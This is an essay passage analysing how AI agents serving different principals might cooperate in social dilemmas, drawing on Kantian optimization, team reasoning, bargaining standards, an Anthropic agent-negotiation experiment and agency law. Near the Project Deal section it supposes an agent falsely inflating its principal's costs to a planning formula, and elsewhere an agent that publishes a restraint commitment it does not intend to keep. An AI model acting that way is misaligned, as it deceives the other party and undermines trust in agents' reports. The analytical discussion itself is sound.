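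## What should an agent do when others may not play their part?

A simple Kantian optimizer in the booking game holds back whether or not it expects the other agent to do the same. If Ana's agent does this and Ben's agent floods, Ana gets nothing. The remedies differ sharply in how they handle this risk. To compare them, suppose that Ben's agent holds back with probability *w* and otherwise floods, and that Ana's agent knows *w* but cannot influence what Ben's agent does.

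If Ana's agent holds back, Ana gets 3 with probability *w* and otherwise nothing, which averages 3*w*. If it floods, she gets 4 with probability *w* and otherwise 1, which averages 1 + 3*w*. As before, flooding is worth exactly 1 more to her, whatever Ben's agent is likely to do. But the average for the two principals is higher if her agent holds back.

| Chance that Ben's agent holds back | Ana's payoff if her agent holds back | Ana's payoff if her agent floods | Average for both principals if Ana's agent holds back | Average for both principals if Ana's agent floods |
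|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 2.33 | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 1.9 |

### Teams whose members may lapse

Bacharach expected that some members of a group would not think of themselves as a team, so he developed what he called circumspect team reasoning, which Gold and Sugden set out formally. Each member identifies with the group with probability *w*, independently of the others. Those who do not identify reason as individuals, so they flood. Those who do identify choose a policy for themselves and whoever else turns out to identify, and each follows its own part. Gold and Sugden compare them to members of an underground organisation who have met only a few of the others but know that everyone took the same oath.

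Suppose the team objective is the average payoff of the two principals, which is 3 if both agents hold back, 2 if one does and 1 if neither does. If the policy is to hold back, both agents do so with probability *w*², exactly one does with probability 2*w*(1 − *w*), and neither does with probability (1 − *w*)². The expected average is

3*w*² + 4*w*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *w*)² = 1 + 2*w*.

A policy of flooding gives 1, and a policy where only one particular agent holds back if it identifies gives 1 + *w*. Bacharach's team reasoner therefore holds back for any *w* above 0. Holding back takes 1 from its own principal and gives 3 to the other, which raises the average by 1 whatever the other agent does.

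Ana can expect only 3*w*. When *w* is below one third, this is less than the 1 she would get if both agents flooded. At a *w* of 0.1, she averages 0.3 while Ben averages 3.9. In *Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation*, Gold (2014) says that Bacharach's team reasoners can end up "suckered" because they cooperate without assurance about the others. A team reasoner whose objective is the average payoff would hold back even if it knew that Ben's agent would flood. Gold describes the team in such cases as smaller than the group whose interests it promotes.

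The odds matter more in Gold and Sugden's own dilemma, where mutual restraint gives each principal 8, mutual flooding gives each 6, and one-sided flooding gives 10 and 0. One-sided restraint now lowers the average from 6 to 5. The policy of holding back gives an expected average of 6 − 2*w* + 4*w*², which exceeds 6 only if *w* is above one half. When the agent holds back, its own principal can expect 8*w*, which exceeds 6 only if *w* is above three quarters. When *w* is between those two values, the agent holds back although its principal would do better under mutual flooding.

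All these results depend on using the average as the team objective. Bacharach left open how a team should rank one-sided restraint against mutual flooding. He also assumed that coming to see a problem as one "for us" gives an agent some sense of how likely others are to see it the same way. That seems optimistic, especially for agents that have never met.

### How much assurance is enough?

Sugden's demand for assurance is meant to spare team reasoners this risk. In *Team reasoning and intentional cooperation for mutual benefit*, Sugden (2014) objects that Bacharach's team reasoner may cooperate even when the other player is almost certain to defect, which leaves no role for reciprocity. He thinks cooperation should benefit every participant, and he measures the benefit against the payoff a player can guarantee itself whatever the others do. In the booking game, an agent can guarantee its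 principal 1 by flooding. Both principals get more than that if both agents show restraint, but if only one does, its principal gets less.

Assurance in Sugden's theory involves more than a high value of *w*. Each member must have reason to believe that the others identify with the team and endorse the same way of reasoning, that the others have reason to believe this too, and so on. Ana's agent cannot assume that it will hold back, since that is what it is trying to decide. But if the two agents have held back many times before, each may have reason to expect the other to do so again and to think that the other expects the same of it.

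Sugden gives no figure for how confident an agent must be, and Gold points out that his team reasoners do not maximise the team's expected payoff under uncertainty. This caution can do harm, because two booking agents who are both ready to hold back will both flood if neither has assurance about the other. Assurance is also not enough by itself, since an agent may have it and still not endorse team reasoning.

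Parfit's R2, whose threshold *k* is 2 in the booking game, also makes restraint depend on what an agent believes about others, and it too does not specify how confident the agent must be. A natural extension would compare Ana's expected payoff from restraint with her payoff if both agents flooded. Her agent would then hold back when 3*w* is greater than 1, that is, when *w* is above one third. On average, Ana would do no worse than under mutual flooding, but when *w* is just above one third, she would still get nothing almost two thirds of the time.

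In a larger group, an agent may have assurance about some members and know that others will not help. Sugden imagines three drivers stuck in the same snowdrift. Digging a way out costs 6, divided equally among those who dig, and is worth 4 to each driver. If all three dig, each gains 2. If only two dig, they gain 1 each and the third driver gains 4. Sugden does not count this as mutually beneficial for all three, because the diggers get nothing from the third driver's part in it. But if the diggers take the third driver's idleness as given, both still do better than if nobody had dug, so digging benefits them both, and the reasoning behind R2 also supports it.

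### Homo moralis

An agent could also give the Kantian question some weight without letting it decide everything. The economists Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, describe an agent that cares partly about its own payoff and partly about what its payoff would be if the other agent did as it does. If it takes action *x* and the other takes action *y*, it values the result at

(1 − κ) · *V*(*x*, *y*) + κ · *V*(*x*, *x*).

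Here *V* is the payoff (the principal's payoff, if the agent has a principal), and κ is a number from 0 to 1 that Alger and Weibull call the degree of morality. An agent with κ = 0 is an ordinary loyal agent, and one with κ = 1 asks only the simple Kantian question.

In the booking game, Ana gets 1 less if her agent holds back than if it floods, whatever Ben's agent does, and her agent gives this loss a weight of 1 − κ. She gets 2 more if both agents hold back than if both flood, and her agent gives this gain a weight of κ. It therefore holds back when 2κ is greater than 1 − κ, that is, when κ is greater than one third. The probability *w* makes no difference, so an agent with a κ of 0.4 holds back even if its partner is certain to flood, and one with a κ of 0.3 floods even if its partner is certain to hold back.

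This happens because flooding gains the same amount in both cases. In Gold and Sugden's dilemma, flooding gains 2 against an agent that holds back and 6 against one that floods, so *w* matters. Homo moralis then holds back if κ is greater than (6 − 4*w*)/(8 − 4*w*). This threshold is three quarters if the other agent is certain to flood and falls to one half if it is certain to hold back. An agent with a κ of 0.8 would hold back even against one that was certain to flood, and would get nothing for its principal. Even an altruist that cared equally about both principals would flood in that position.

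Alger and Weibull offer an evolutionary explanation of why such preferences might exist. In their model, members of a large population meet in pairs without knowing each other's preferences, and success depends on actual payoffs. Evolution favours a κ equal to the index of assortativity, which measures how much more likely individuals are to meet a given type if they belong to that type themselves. Suppose that, in a version of the booking game, agents that hold back meet a partner that also holds back with probability *w*₁, while agents that flood meet a partner that holds back with probability *w*₂. Agents that hold back average 3*w*₁ and agents that flood average 1 + 3*w*₂, so restraint does better when *w*₁ exceeds *w*₂ by more than 1/3. If pairs form at random, the two probabilities are equal and evolution favours selfishness. This explains how restraint could spread, but it doesn't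 give an agent a reason to hold back when it already knows its partner will flood.

### When Kantians meet Nash optimizers

A multiplicative Kantian considers scaling everyone's action by the same factor, and whether others can exploit it depends on which action it treats as zero. *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization* (Sloev and Lianos, 2026) shows this for a class of games that includes the earlier effort game. In that game, a Nash optimizer always chooses an effort of one half. A Kantian paired with it chooses about 0.81, the effort at which it would not want to scale both efforts up or down. The Kantian's principal gets about 0.65 and the other principal about 1.06, whereas with two Nash optimizers each principal would get 0.75.

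Now suppose the Kantian measures only effort above one half, the amount a Nash optimizer would contribute anyway. The Nash optimizer's extra effort is zero and stays zero when multiplied by any factor. The Kantian therefore compares changes in its own effort alone, so it also chooses one half, and each principal gets 0.75. Two Kantians can still choose an effort of 1 and get 1 for each principal. They could also remain at zero extra effort, but Sloev and Lianos assume they select the better equilibrium. On that assumption, a Kantian never does worse than a Nash optimizer would against the same partner.

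The booking game already has this reference point if the Kantian measures restraint by the probability of holding back, because flooding then counts as zero. A multiplicative Kantian that knows Ben's agent will flood also floods, whereas a simple Kantian holds back. But this protection works only if the agent knows about its partner. Sloev and Lianos assume that agents can observe each other's type when they argue that Kantian behaviour would survive in a mixed population. An agent that cannot tell whom it is facing still faces an uncertain *w*.

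In *Moral Geometry*, Sloev and Lianos (2026) go further and let the Kantian choose its scale strategically. Before the players act, the Kantian publicly and irreversibly announces a scale on which it will measure both players' actions. It can stretch the scale in some places and compress it in others, so that the same percentage increase moves one player's action more than the other's.

In one example, two firms sell similar products and each sets a price. Two Nash optimizers earn 44.44 each. A Kantian that uses the ordinary price scale against a Nash optimizer charges too much and earns 42.86. With a well-chosen scale it earns 44.64, the same as if it set its price first and the other firm responded. The Kantian can gain this advantage only when the other player responds to an increase by increasing its own action. If firms instead choose how much to produce, and each cuts back when the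 other expands, the Kantian can get as close as it likes to the Nash payoff but cannot exceed it. In the booking game, a Nash optimizer floods whatever the other agent does, so the Kantian has no response to exploit.

It is doubtful that a firm that picks its scale this way is still a Kantian. Sloev and Lianos argue that using one scale for both players preserves the ethical interpretation, and that separate scales would abandon the principle that the same rule applies to everyone. But in the price example, the chosen scale makes the imagined common change move the other firm's price by a quarter as much as the Kantian's own, which is exactly how much the other firm would really raise its price in response. The question "What if we both did this?" becomes a forecast of the rival's behaviour, and the firm chose that version because it was profitable. The Nash reference point is easier to defend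 as Kantian, because any agent could adopt it as a general rule and it amounts to refusing to be the only one making an extra effort.

### Where could artificial agents get assurance?

Artificial agents could rely on public commitments and past experience, as people do. Ana's agent, or the company that runs it, could publish a commitment to hold back whenever its partner has published the same commitment. Other agents would then know what it proposes to do, but publishing takes almost no effort, and an agent that intends to flood also gains if its partner believes the commitment. A good record makes the commitment more credible, but it becomes a poor guide to what the agent will do if the company updates the agent or its principal gives it new instructions.

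Under escrow, each principal would leave a deposit with a third party and lose it if its agent broke the commitment by flooding. If the third party always detects flooding, the deposit, like the charge on flooding, must be above 1. If it detects only one case in ten, the deposit must be above 10. The third party must also be able to tell flooding from a busy agent's legitimate requests. Agents that operate in different countries or on rival platforms may have no third party they all trust.

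Programs might also inspect each other's code. Suppose Ana's agent is a program that holds back if the other program is an exact copy of itself, and otherwise floods. If both principals use this program, each gets 3, and a principal who switched to a different one would get at most 1. Even a completely loyal agent would have reason to recommend it, although the choice between programs is no longer a true dilemma. But a trivial difference, such as a renamed variable, leads both agents to flood. A more flexible program could run the other one to predict its choice. If the other program does the same, though, neither finishes because each needs the other's result first, much like the circle that Regan had to avoid.

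Inspection is harder when an agent runs on a large neural network. Its behaviour depends on billions of parameters and on its principal's instructions, and nobody can reliably predict from these what it will do in every new situation. Ana may not want to show her instructions to Ben's agent, because it could learn from them how much an appointment is worth to her. Even if she shows them, Ben's agent still needs proof that the program it inspected is the one that will send the requests.

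## Which joint plan is best when principals have unequal stakes?

Even agents that fully trust one another must choose a joint plan, and when their principals bear different burdens, reasonable standards for choosing lead to different plans. This problem doesn't arise in the booking game because mutual restraint gives Ana and Ben equal payoffs and the highest total. It arises in the earlier effort game if effort burdens Ben more than it burdens Ana.

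### One resource, unequal costs

Ana's agent puts an effort of *x*₁ into maintaining a shared resource, and Ben's agent puts in *x*₂. Both principals benefit equally from the total, but the same effort costs Ben four times as much as it costs Ana:

Ana gets *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *x*₁²

Ben gets *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 4*x*₂²

Suppose first that each agent does the best it can for its own principal. Ana's agent chooses an effort of one half, as before. Ben's marginal benefit from his agent's effort is 1 and his marginal cost is 8*x*₂, so his agent chooses one eighth. These choices are the only Nash equilibrium. Ana gets 0.625 − 0.25 = 0.375, and Ben gets 0.625 − 0.0625 = 0.5625. Ben does better than Ana despite his higher costs, because her agent supplies most of the effort.

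Roemer's multiplicative version of Kantian optimization selects efforts such that no agent would want to multiply everyone's effort by a common factor *r*. Ana would get *r*(*x*₁ + *x*₂) − *r*²*x*₁², which is largest at *r* = 1 only if *x*₁ + *x*₂ = 2*x*₁². The condition for Ben is *x*₁ + *x*₂ = 8*x*₂². Together these conditions imply that *x*₁ = 2*x*₂, so 3*x*₂ = 8*x*₂². The efforts are 0.75 for Ana and 0.375 for Ben, and each principal gets 0.5625.

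In the additive version, no agent would want to add the same amount to both efforts. A small addition to both benefits each principal at a rate of 2, but the extra effort lowers Ana's payoff at a rate of 2*x*₁ and Ben's at a rate of 8*x*₂. These rates balance when *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0.25, which gives Ana 0.25 and Ben 1.

| Joint plan | Effort by Ana's agent | Effort by Ben's agent | Ana gets | Ben gets |
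|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.5625 |
| Multiplicative Kantian | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.5625 | 0.5625 |
| Additive Kantian | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

Both Kantian plans are Pareto efficient, as Roemer's theorem guarantees, but neither makes both principals better off than they are at the Nash equilibrium. The multiplicative plan gives Ana the whole gain and Ben none, and the additive plan leaves Ana a third worse off. Other efficient plans would benefit both, giving Ana between 0.375 and 0.5625 and Ben between 0.5625 and about 0.86.

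Grillo (2026), in *Cooperation via Universalization in Asymmetric Social Dilemmas*, gives a case in which the multiplicative plan also leaves someone worse off. Two people with incomes of 1 and 3 contribute to a public good, and each person's payoff is the total contribution multiplied by the income that person keeps. In the Nash equilibrium, the richer person contributes 1.5 and gets 2.25, while the poorer person contributes nothing and gets 1.5. In the multiplicative equilibrium, both contribute half their income, which raises the richer person's payoff to 3 but lowers the poorer person's to 1. Grillo considers this a serious limitation because he thinks the point of cooperation is that everyone involved benefits.

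### Changing the labels changes the answer

The Kantian plans also depend on how the agents measure their effort. Suppose Ben's agent starts counting its effort in half-units, so that it reports an effort of 0.25 as 0.5. The possible outcomes and payoffs stay the same, and so does the Nash equilibrium. But if both agents add the same reported amount, Ben's agent now adds only half as much real effort as Ana's. In the original units, the additive plan becomes 0.75 for Ana's agent and 0.375 for Ben's, which is the old multiplicative plan. The change of units alone lowers Ben's payoff from 1 to 0.5625 and raises Ana's from 0.25 to 0.5625.

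Relabelling the actions without changing their consequences doesn't change the Nash equilibria but can change the Kantian ones. Economists call this strategic non-equivalence. A change of units doesn't affect multiplicative Kantian equilibria, because doubling an effort is the same change in any unit. In this game, measuring cost instead of effort doesn't affect them either. Cost is proportional to the square of effort, so multiplying both efforts by *r* multiplies both costs by *r*².

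With other cost functions, the multiplicative plan changes too. Sloev and Lianos (2026), in *The Scale of Universalization in Multiplicative Kantian Equilibrium*, describe two countries that each benefit from the total reduction in emissions and pay for their own share. Each additional unit of reduction costs a country more than the last, and reductions cost the second country more than the first. "Doing the same" could mean changing emission reductions by the same percentage or changing spending by the same percentage.

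| | First country gets | Second country gets |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 1.50 | 1.80 |
| Both scale their emission reductions | 2.19 | 1.83 |
| Both scale their spending | 2.03 | 2.03 |

Either reading is a natural way to understand a country doing its part. The second country gains 0.03 under one reading and 0.23 under the other, so its negotiators would have a strong reason to talk in terms of spending.

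Sher objected that Kantian equilibrium requires a morally privileged way of measuring agents' actions, as well as information about what the agents want. As Sloev and Lianos report the exchange, Roemer accepted that the measure matters but did not regard this as merely a defect. He replied that people who want to cooperate have to find the relevant symmetry in their situation, so the way they describe their actions is part of the model's moral content.

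Roemer's reply is plausible for groups that already agree on what counts as a fair contribution. It helps less when agents have different principals, because each agent can propose a measure of equal contribution that favours its own side. The Kantian question cannot settle which measure to use, because the agents need a common measure before they can ask it.

### How many efficient plans can be Kantian?

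The multiplicative test normally scales effort measured from zero, but a group could choose another starting point. Suppose the group requires Ana's agent to put in at least 0.75 and applies the test only to effort above that minimum. In the additive plan, where the efforts are 1 and 0.25, each agent has 0.25 of effort to scale. Multiplying both amounts by the same factor changes each by the same amount, so the additive plan passes the multiplicative test.

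Sloev and Lianos (2026), in *The Full Pareto Frontier as Kantian Equilibria*, prove that this works for every efficient plan in which all agents make some effort. They assume that payoffs are concave, which roughly means that extra effort brings diminishing returns, and that effort by others either always helps or always harms. For two agents, the proof has three steps:

1. At an efficient plan, there is a direction in which the agents could change their efforts together so that, for a very small change, neither principal gains or loses. If there were no such direction, some joint change would benefit both.
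2. Move back a little from the plan along this direction, so that both efforts fall, and make the result the new starting point.
3. Scaling the effort above this point now moves the agents along the same direction. Because payoffs are concave, no principal gains from moving either way, so the plan is a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium.

Some plans covered by this result are very bad for one side. If Ana's agent makes an effort of 1.5 and Ben's 0.1875, Ben gets about 1.55 and Ana gets −0.56, although she would get 0 if neither agent did anything. This plan is efficient, since any change that helps Ana hurts Ben. It becomes a Kantian equilibrium if Ana's agent has to start from an effort of about 1.41.

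Sloev and Lianos conclude that Kantian reasoning can lead a group to an efficient outcome, and that the starting points determine which one. They leave open how a group would agree on starting points, but suggest that people often find it easier to agree on minimum standards than on a final distribution. That may be true of people who have not worked out which distribution the starting points lead to, but agents that can calculate this will recognize that they are still bargaining over the distribution.

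An agent who already has a standard of equal treatment can universalize to work out which action it requires. But universalizing does not supply the standard, so it does not by itself settle what is fair.

Some standards are easier to defend than others. Sloev and Lianos proposed starting from the Nash efforts, to protect Kantians from free-riders. In this case, the agents scale only their effort above 0.5 for Ana's agent and above 0.125 for Ben's. This gives efforts of about 0.81 and 0.32 and payoffs of 0.47 and 0.72, so both principals gain. Grillo compares consequences instead of efforts, counting actions as alike if they jointly give every agent the same gain over the Nash equilibrium. Each agent then wants the largest gain that all can share, which gives payoffs of about 0.50 for Ana and 0.68 for Ben. But Grillo also shows that agents could reach any efficient plan that is better for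 everyone than the Nash equilibrium, if they counted actions as alike when the gains were in that plan's proportions. His approach rules out plans that harm a participant, but the agents still have to choose the proportions.

### What should a team aim for?

Team reasoners have to make this choice openly, because they cannot rank joint plans without a team objective. At a minimum, Bacharach required a team to prefer one plan to another if the first is better for some members and worse for none. This rules out the Nash equilibrium here, but it doesn't help the team choose among efficient plans.

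Many papers on team reasoning use the total or average payoff as an example of a team's objective. In this game, the additive plan achieves the highest total, 1.25. Ana's agent works hard because its effort is a small burden, and Ben receives most of the benefit. Gold notes that such an objective can explain why a person might accept martyrdom for the good of the group, and that it appeals mainly to theorists with psychological interests, like Bacharach, or moral ones, like Regan. A loyal agent for Ana would find the additive plan hard to accept, since she would do better without cooperation.

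Ben could compensate Ana for this by paying her. If the payoffs are in money and he pays her 0.25, she ends up with 0.50 and he ends up with 0.75, which is better for both than the plan that scales effort above the Nash level. But Karpus and Radzvilas assume that team members cannot share their payoffs, because otherwise the options would have to include the possible payments from the start.

Adding payoffs also requires a common unit. If we measured Ana's payoffs in units one third the size, all her numbers would triple, and the plan with the highest total would then give her 0.72 and Ben 0.17 in the old units. Standard utility theory gives no basis for choosing between these units, because its numbers represent only the relative strengths of one person's preferences, which stay the same when all that person's numbers triple.

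Nash bargaining avoids this difficulty. It picks the plan that maximises the product of the members' gains over what they would get without an agreement. Tripling one member's payoffs triples the product for every plan, so the ranking stays the same. According to Gold, Bacharach proposed the testable hypothesis that people who know nothing about each other beyond the game will use principles of fairness like those behind Nash bargaining. If the Nash equilibrium is the fallback, the plan gives Ana 0.47 and Ben 0.72. In this example, the agents reach the same plan by scaling their effort above the Nash level.

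Sugden's standard of mutual benefit requires that each member get more than it could guarantee itself, and that each member's participation be necessary for this. Ana's guarantee is 0.25, the most her agent could get her if Ben's agent did nothing. Ben's guarantee is 0.0625. The additive plan narrowly fails because it gives Ana exactly 0.25. The Nash equilibrium passes, since each principal gets more than its guarantee and needs the other's effort to get it. Karpus and Gold point out that Sugden's definition doesn't exclude inefficient outcomes like this one, so a team needs a further criterion to choose a plan.

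Karpus and Radzvilas (2017), in *Team Reasoning and a Measure of Mutual Advantage in Games*, supply a ranking. They measure each member's advantage as

(payoff − reference payoff) / (best possible payoff − reference payoff).

The team picks the plan that makes the smallest of these fractions as large as possible, provided that every member gets at least its guarantee. Each fraction compares a member only with itself, so changing the unit of payoff doesn't change which plan is picked. The preferred reference payoff is the worst a member could get if all the players might reason individually. In this game, the effort level that is best for each agent's own principal doesn't depend on what the other agent does, so the reference payoffs are the Nash payoffs.

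The formula uses each agent's best possible payoff, which doesn't exist if efforts are unlimited. If neither agent's effort can exceed 1, Ana could get at most 1.25 and Ben at most 1.0625. The best plan then gives each about 16% of their own largest possible gain, so Ana gets 0.52 and Ben 0.64. Raising the limit far above 1 brings the plan close to the one with equal gains, even though neither agent's effort would have reached 1 anyway. It seems odd that efforts neither agent intends to make affect how the gains are divided.

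Karpus and Radzvilas also consider using each member's guarantee as the reference payoff, which is closer to Sugden's idea. In this game, Ana then gets 0.62 and Ben gets 0.43. This leaves Ben worse off than in the Nash equilibrium, even though the objective is meant to produce mutual advantage.

| Standard for choosing the plan | Ana gets | Ben gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
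| Nash bargaining from the Nash payoffs | 0.47 | 0.72 | 1.19 |
| Equal gains over the Nash payoffs | 0.50 | 0.68 | 1.18 |
| Mutual advantage over the Nash payoffs, with efforts up to 1 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 1.16 |
| Mutual advantage over guaranteed payoffs | 0.62 | 0.43 | 1.06 |

In another approach, virtual bargaining, people ask what they would agree to if they could bargain. Misyak, Chater and colleagues suggest, in Gold's account, that if the answer is obvious, people can act on it without bargaining. Mutual restraint is the obvious agreement in the booking game, but the answer is much less clear here, because sensible negotiators might reach any of the deals in the table's three middle rows. Two agents that guessed different deals would make mismatched efforts.

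For loyal agents, the most important difference is between the three middle rows and the other two. The three middle plans all leave both principals better off than without cooperation, and they differ by less than a tenth of a point for either principal, so both agents could recommend any of them. But this comparison treats the Nash equilibrium as a fair baseline, which Ana might dispute. Ben starts out ahead of her only because her agent does four times as much work as his, and a plan that divides the gains from that baseline preserves much of his lead.

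### Principals who field several agents

Suppose Ana adds two agents who do no work but count as members of the team, so that she has three agents and Ben has one. If the team maximises the average payoff per *agent*, and each agent's payoff is its principal's, then Ana's payoff counts three times and Ben's once. The best plan gives her 0.72 and him 0.17, the same as if she had tripled her payoff numbers.

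Ana can get the same result from additive Kantians by dividing her work among three agents. Each agent imagines everyone adding the same amount of effort, but Ana's side now adds three times as much as Ben's. She therefore bears a larger share of any imagined increase and he bears a smaller one, so her side ends up doing less and his doing more. Dividing the work has no effect with multiplicative Kantians, because raising every agent's effort by 10% raises Ana's total by 10% however many agents she uses.

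The bargaining standards also respond differently to extra agents. If Ana's gain enters the Nash product three times, she gets 0.52 and Ben 0.65. This shifts the division in her favour but can't push Ben below his Nash payoff. Extra agents don't affect the measure of Karpus and Radzvilas, because repeating some of the fractions in a set doesn't change which is smallest.

Software agents are easy to copy, so giving each agent equal weight encourages principals to send more of them. Giving each principal equal weight removes this incentive, provided that the team can tell which agents work for whom, though a company might still register subsidiaries as separate principals. It also gives a hospital with thousands of patients the same say as one person looking for a convenient appointment. Whether that is fair depends on whether the team exists to benefit people, which favors the plan with the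 highest total, or to strike a deal between the parties, which favors the bargaining standards.

### When one side has a better negotiator

Principals with one agent each can still have unequal representation if one agent is more capable. *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, measured how much this matters when agents bargain for their own principals. In December 2025 the company set up a marketplace for 69 of its employees, each with a budget of $100. Its AI model Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should negotiate. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging platform without consulting anyone.

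The researchers ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus runs led to real exchanges, with 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants learned which run was real only after completing a survey on all four.

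People with Opus agents did better than people with Haiku agents. In the mixed runs, they completed about two more deals each. Across all four runs, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are substantial because the median price was only $12. The same buyer paid the same seller $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. The researchers caution that the averages might overstate the effect of bargaining skill if Opus agents were also better at finding good opportunities.

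The participants hardly seemed to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus deals at 4.05 and Haiku deals at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus had bought and sold for them and 11 preferred what Haiku had, a split that could easily be due to chance. With so few people, a modest preference for the better agent could have gone undetected. They were also all volunteers from one company, and Anthropic had not made the market especially competitive.

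Telling an agent to bargain harder did not make up for a weaker model. Sellers who had asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from their higher asking prices, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. Buyers who had asked for aggressive tactics did not pay less.

These agents were haggling over goods, not choosing a joint plan for a team. But if Ana's and Ben's agents negotiated over the plans in the table, the more capable one could probably shift the result towards its own principal in the same way, and the other principal might still be quite satisfied. The agents could prevent this by adopting a formula beforehand that calculates the plan from each principal's costs, but they would then depend on honest reports of those costs. If the formula chose the plan with the highest total payoff, for example, Ben's agent could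 claim that effort costs Ben twice as much as it really does. The formula would then require half as much effort from Ben's agent, which would raise Ben's payoff from 1 to 1.06 and cut Ana's from 0.25 to 0.125.

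## Does an agent betray its principal by reasoning this way?

Even when a joint plan is fair to both principals, an agent that does its part in a true dilemma passes up a gain for its own principal. Ana might call this a betrayal. Of the four remedies, Kantian optimization offers the best defense against this charge, because a Kantian optimizer ranks outcomes only by its own principal's payoff. If Ana's agent reasons this way, it gives Ben's payoff no weight, so it never trades Ana's interests for his.

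But an agent can rank outcomes entirely by Ana's payoff and still choose an act that it knows is worse for her. If Ben's agent chooses independently, holding back lowers Ana's payoff by 1 whatever Ben's agent does. Suppose a broker could sell a client's shares before the price falls, but keeps them because all clients would lose if every broker rushed to sell. The client could reasonably complain, even though the broker was thinking only of that client's money.

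The Kantian defence also weakens when the agents have different roles. In the earlier case of the free slot, Ana's agent gave the slot to Ben after imagining that chance had assigned the roles. It ranked outcomes by what Ana might have received in somebody else's position, but in her actual position she lost 2.

So the defence shows that the agent has no divided motives, but not that the agent serves Ana well. Whether the agent betrays her depends on what loyalty requires.

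### Three readings of loyalty

On the *best-act* reading, a loyal agent does whatever is best for its principal on each occasion, given what others do. On the *best-policy* reading, it follows the standing policy that serves its principal best, taking into account how the policy affects the way others treat the agent. On the *authorisation* reading, it does what its principal would authorise if she understood the situation.

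Under the best-act reading, an agent betrays its principal whenever any of the four remedies leads it to show restraint in a true dilemma. Following them is no betrayal in Hi-Lo, where choosing high is the best act if the other agent also chooses it.

The best-policy reading is more favourable to restraint if other agents can detect the policy. Suppose a share *s* of the agents Ana's agent meets hold back with any agent that holds back with them, while the rest always flood. Suppose also that the two sides can recognise each other's policies. If Ana's agent always floods, she gets 1 each time. If it holds back only with those that reciprocate, she averages 3*s* + (1 − *s*), or 1 + 2*s*. If it always holds back, she averages 3*s*. When *s* is one quarter, these policies give her 1, 1.5 and 0.75.

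Conditional restraint is therefore better for Ana than constant flooding, however few agents reciprocate, and unconditional restraint is never her best policy. But if nobody can detect her agent's policy, constant flooding is best. The best policy for Ana also isn't necessarily fair. If some agents hold back with everybody, her agent does best by flooding against them and collecting 4.

On the authorisation reading, the answer depends on what Ana would authorise. The payoffs measure how well things go for her, but she may also want things that do not benefit her. She might dislike free-riding, or not want anyone to clog a clinic's booking system in her name. But if she cares only about her own appointments, and must instruct her agent without knowing or influencing what Ben tells his, she will authorise flooding for the same reason a best-act agent would choose it.

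The table applies the three readings to the remedies when they call for restraint in a true dilemma.

| Remedy | Best act | Best policy | Authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit's revision | Disloyal | Loyal if the agent's restraint wins restraint from others, which is unlikely in a large group | Loyal if the principal objects to free-riding or expects restraint in return |
| Regan's cooperation | Disloyal | The version adapted for loyal agents can pass if cooperators recognise one another; the original can sacrifice a principal for a larger total | Few principals would authorise the original, and more would authorise the adapted version |
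| Team reasoning | Disloyal | Sugden's version can pass because it requires assurance; Bacharach's fails when partners are unreliable | Depends on the team objective and the partners |
| Simple Kantian optimization | Disloyal | Disloyal, because others can exploit unconditional restraint | Loyal with partners the principal trusts, and hard to justify to her otherwise |

The team's objective matters because a principal has little reason to join a team that leaves her worse off. In the effort game with unequal costs, the plan with the highest total payoff left Ana worse off. She might authorise her agent to join a team that divides the gains, but probably not one that only maximises the total.

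Ana's complaint is decisive only on the best-act reading. That is also an odd standard for a principal to insist on when others can see that she does. If Ana demands the best act on every occasion, agents that would have held back along with hers no longer have a reason to, and she gets 1 instead of 3.

### What does the law require?

American law mostly supports the authorisation reading, but requires more than a guess about what the principal would say. Courts often rely on the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's summary of the common law. Under section 8.01, an agent has a fiduciary duty of loyalty, which is a strict legal duty to put the principal's interests first in everything it does as an agent.

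Taken alone, this sounds like the best-act reading, but according to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent acts both on the principal's behalf and "subject to the principal's control". An agent has actual authority for an act if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants the act done. If Ana tells her agent to hold back, the agent does not breach its duty by obeying, even though flooding would have gained her 1.

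Consent can also excuse conduct that would otherwise be disloyal. Under section 8.06, the agent must seek this consent in good faith, disclose the facts that would reasonably affect the principal's judgment, and deal fairly with her. The consent must cover either a specific act or a type of act that the parties could expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. Ana could therefore consent to a policy such as "hold back whenever the other agent has committed to doing the same". A policy such as "do whatever is best for everyone" is probably too vague.

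If Ana has said nothing, her agent can look to her general aims and to custom. It could reasonably assume that she wants it to follow the ordinary etiquette of a booking system, but less easily that she wants to give up appointments for a stranger. She might have agreed to that if asked, but this does not amount to consent.

If Ana's agent uses team reasoning, it does not become Ben's agent by counting his payoff, because Ben has not appointed it and cannot give it instructions. It therefore does not seem to violate the legal restriction on acting for two sides of the same transaction without the informed consent of both. It may still breach its duty to Ana by giving up her interests for his. A Kantian optimizer does not appear to serve Ben, but it still has to explain why it passed up a benefit for Ana.

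These rules govern people and companies. Under a comment in the Restatement, computer programs are instruments of whoever uses them, so a booking program has no legal duty to Ana, although the company that runs it for her may. The law also defines agents more narrowly than economics does. In *Disloyal Agents*, DeMott (2007) explains that garage mechanics and architects count as agents in a broader sense because customers leave some decisions to them, whereas a common-law agent has power to affect the principal's legal relations. A program that makes binding appointments at least resembles a common-law agent in this respect.

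### Lawyers who refuse to fight

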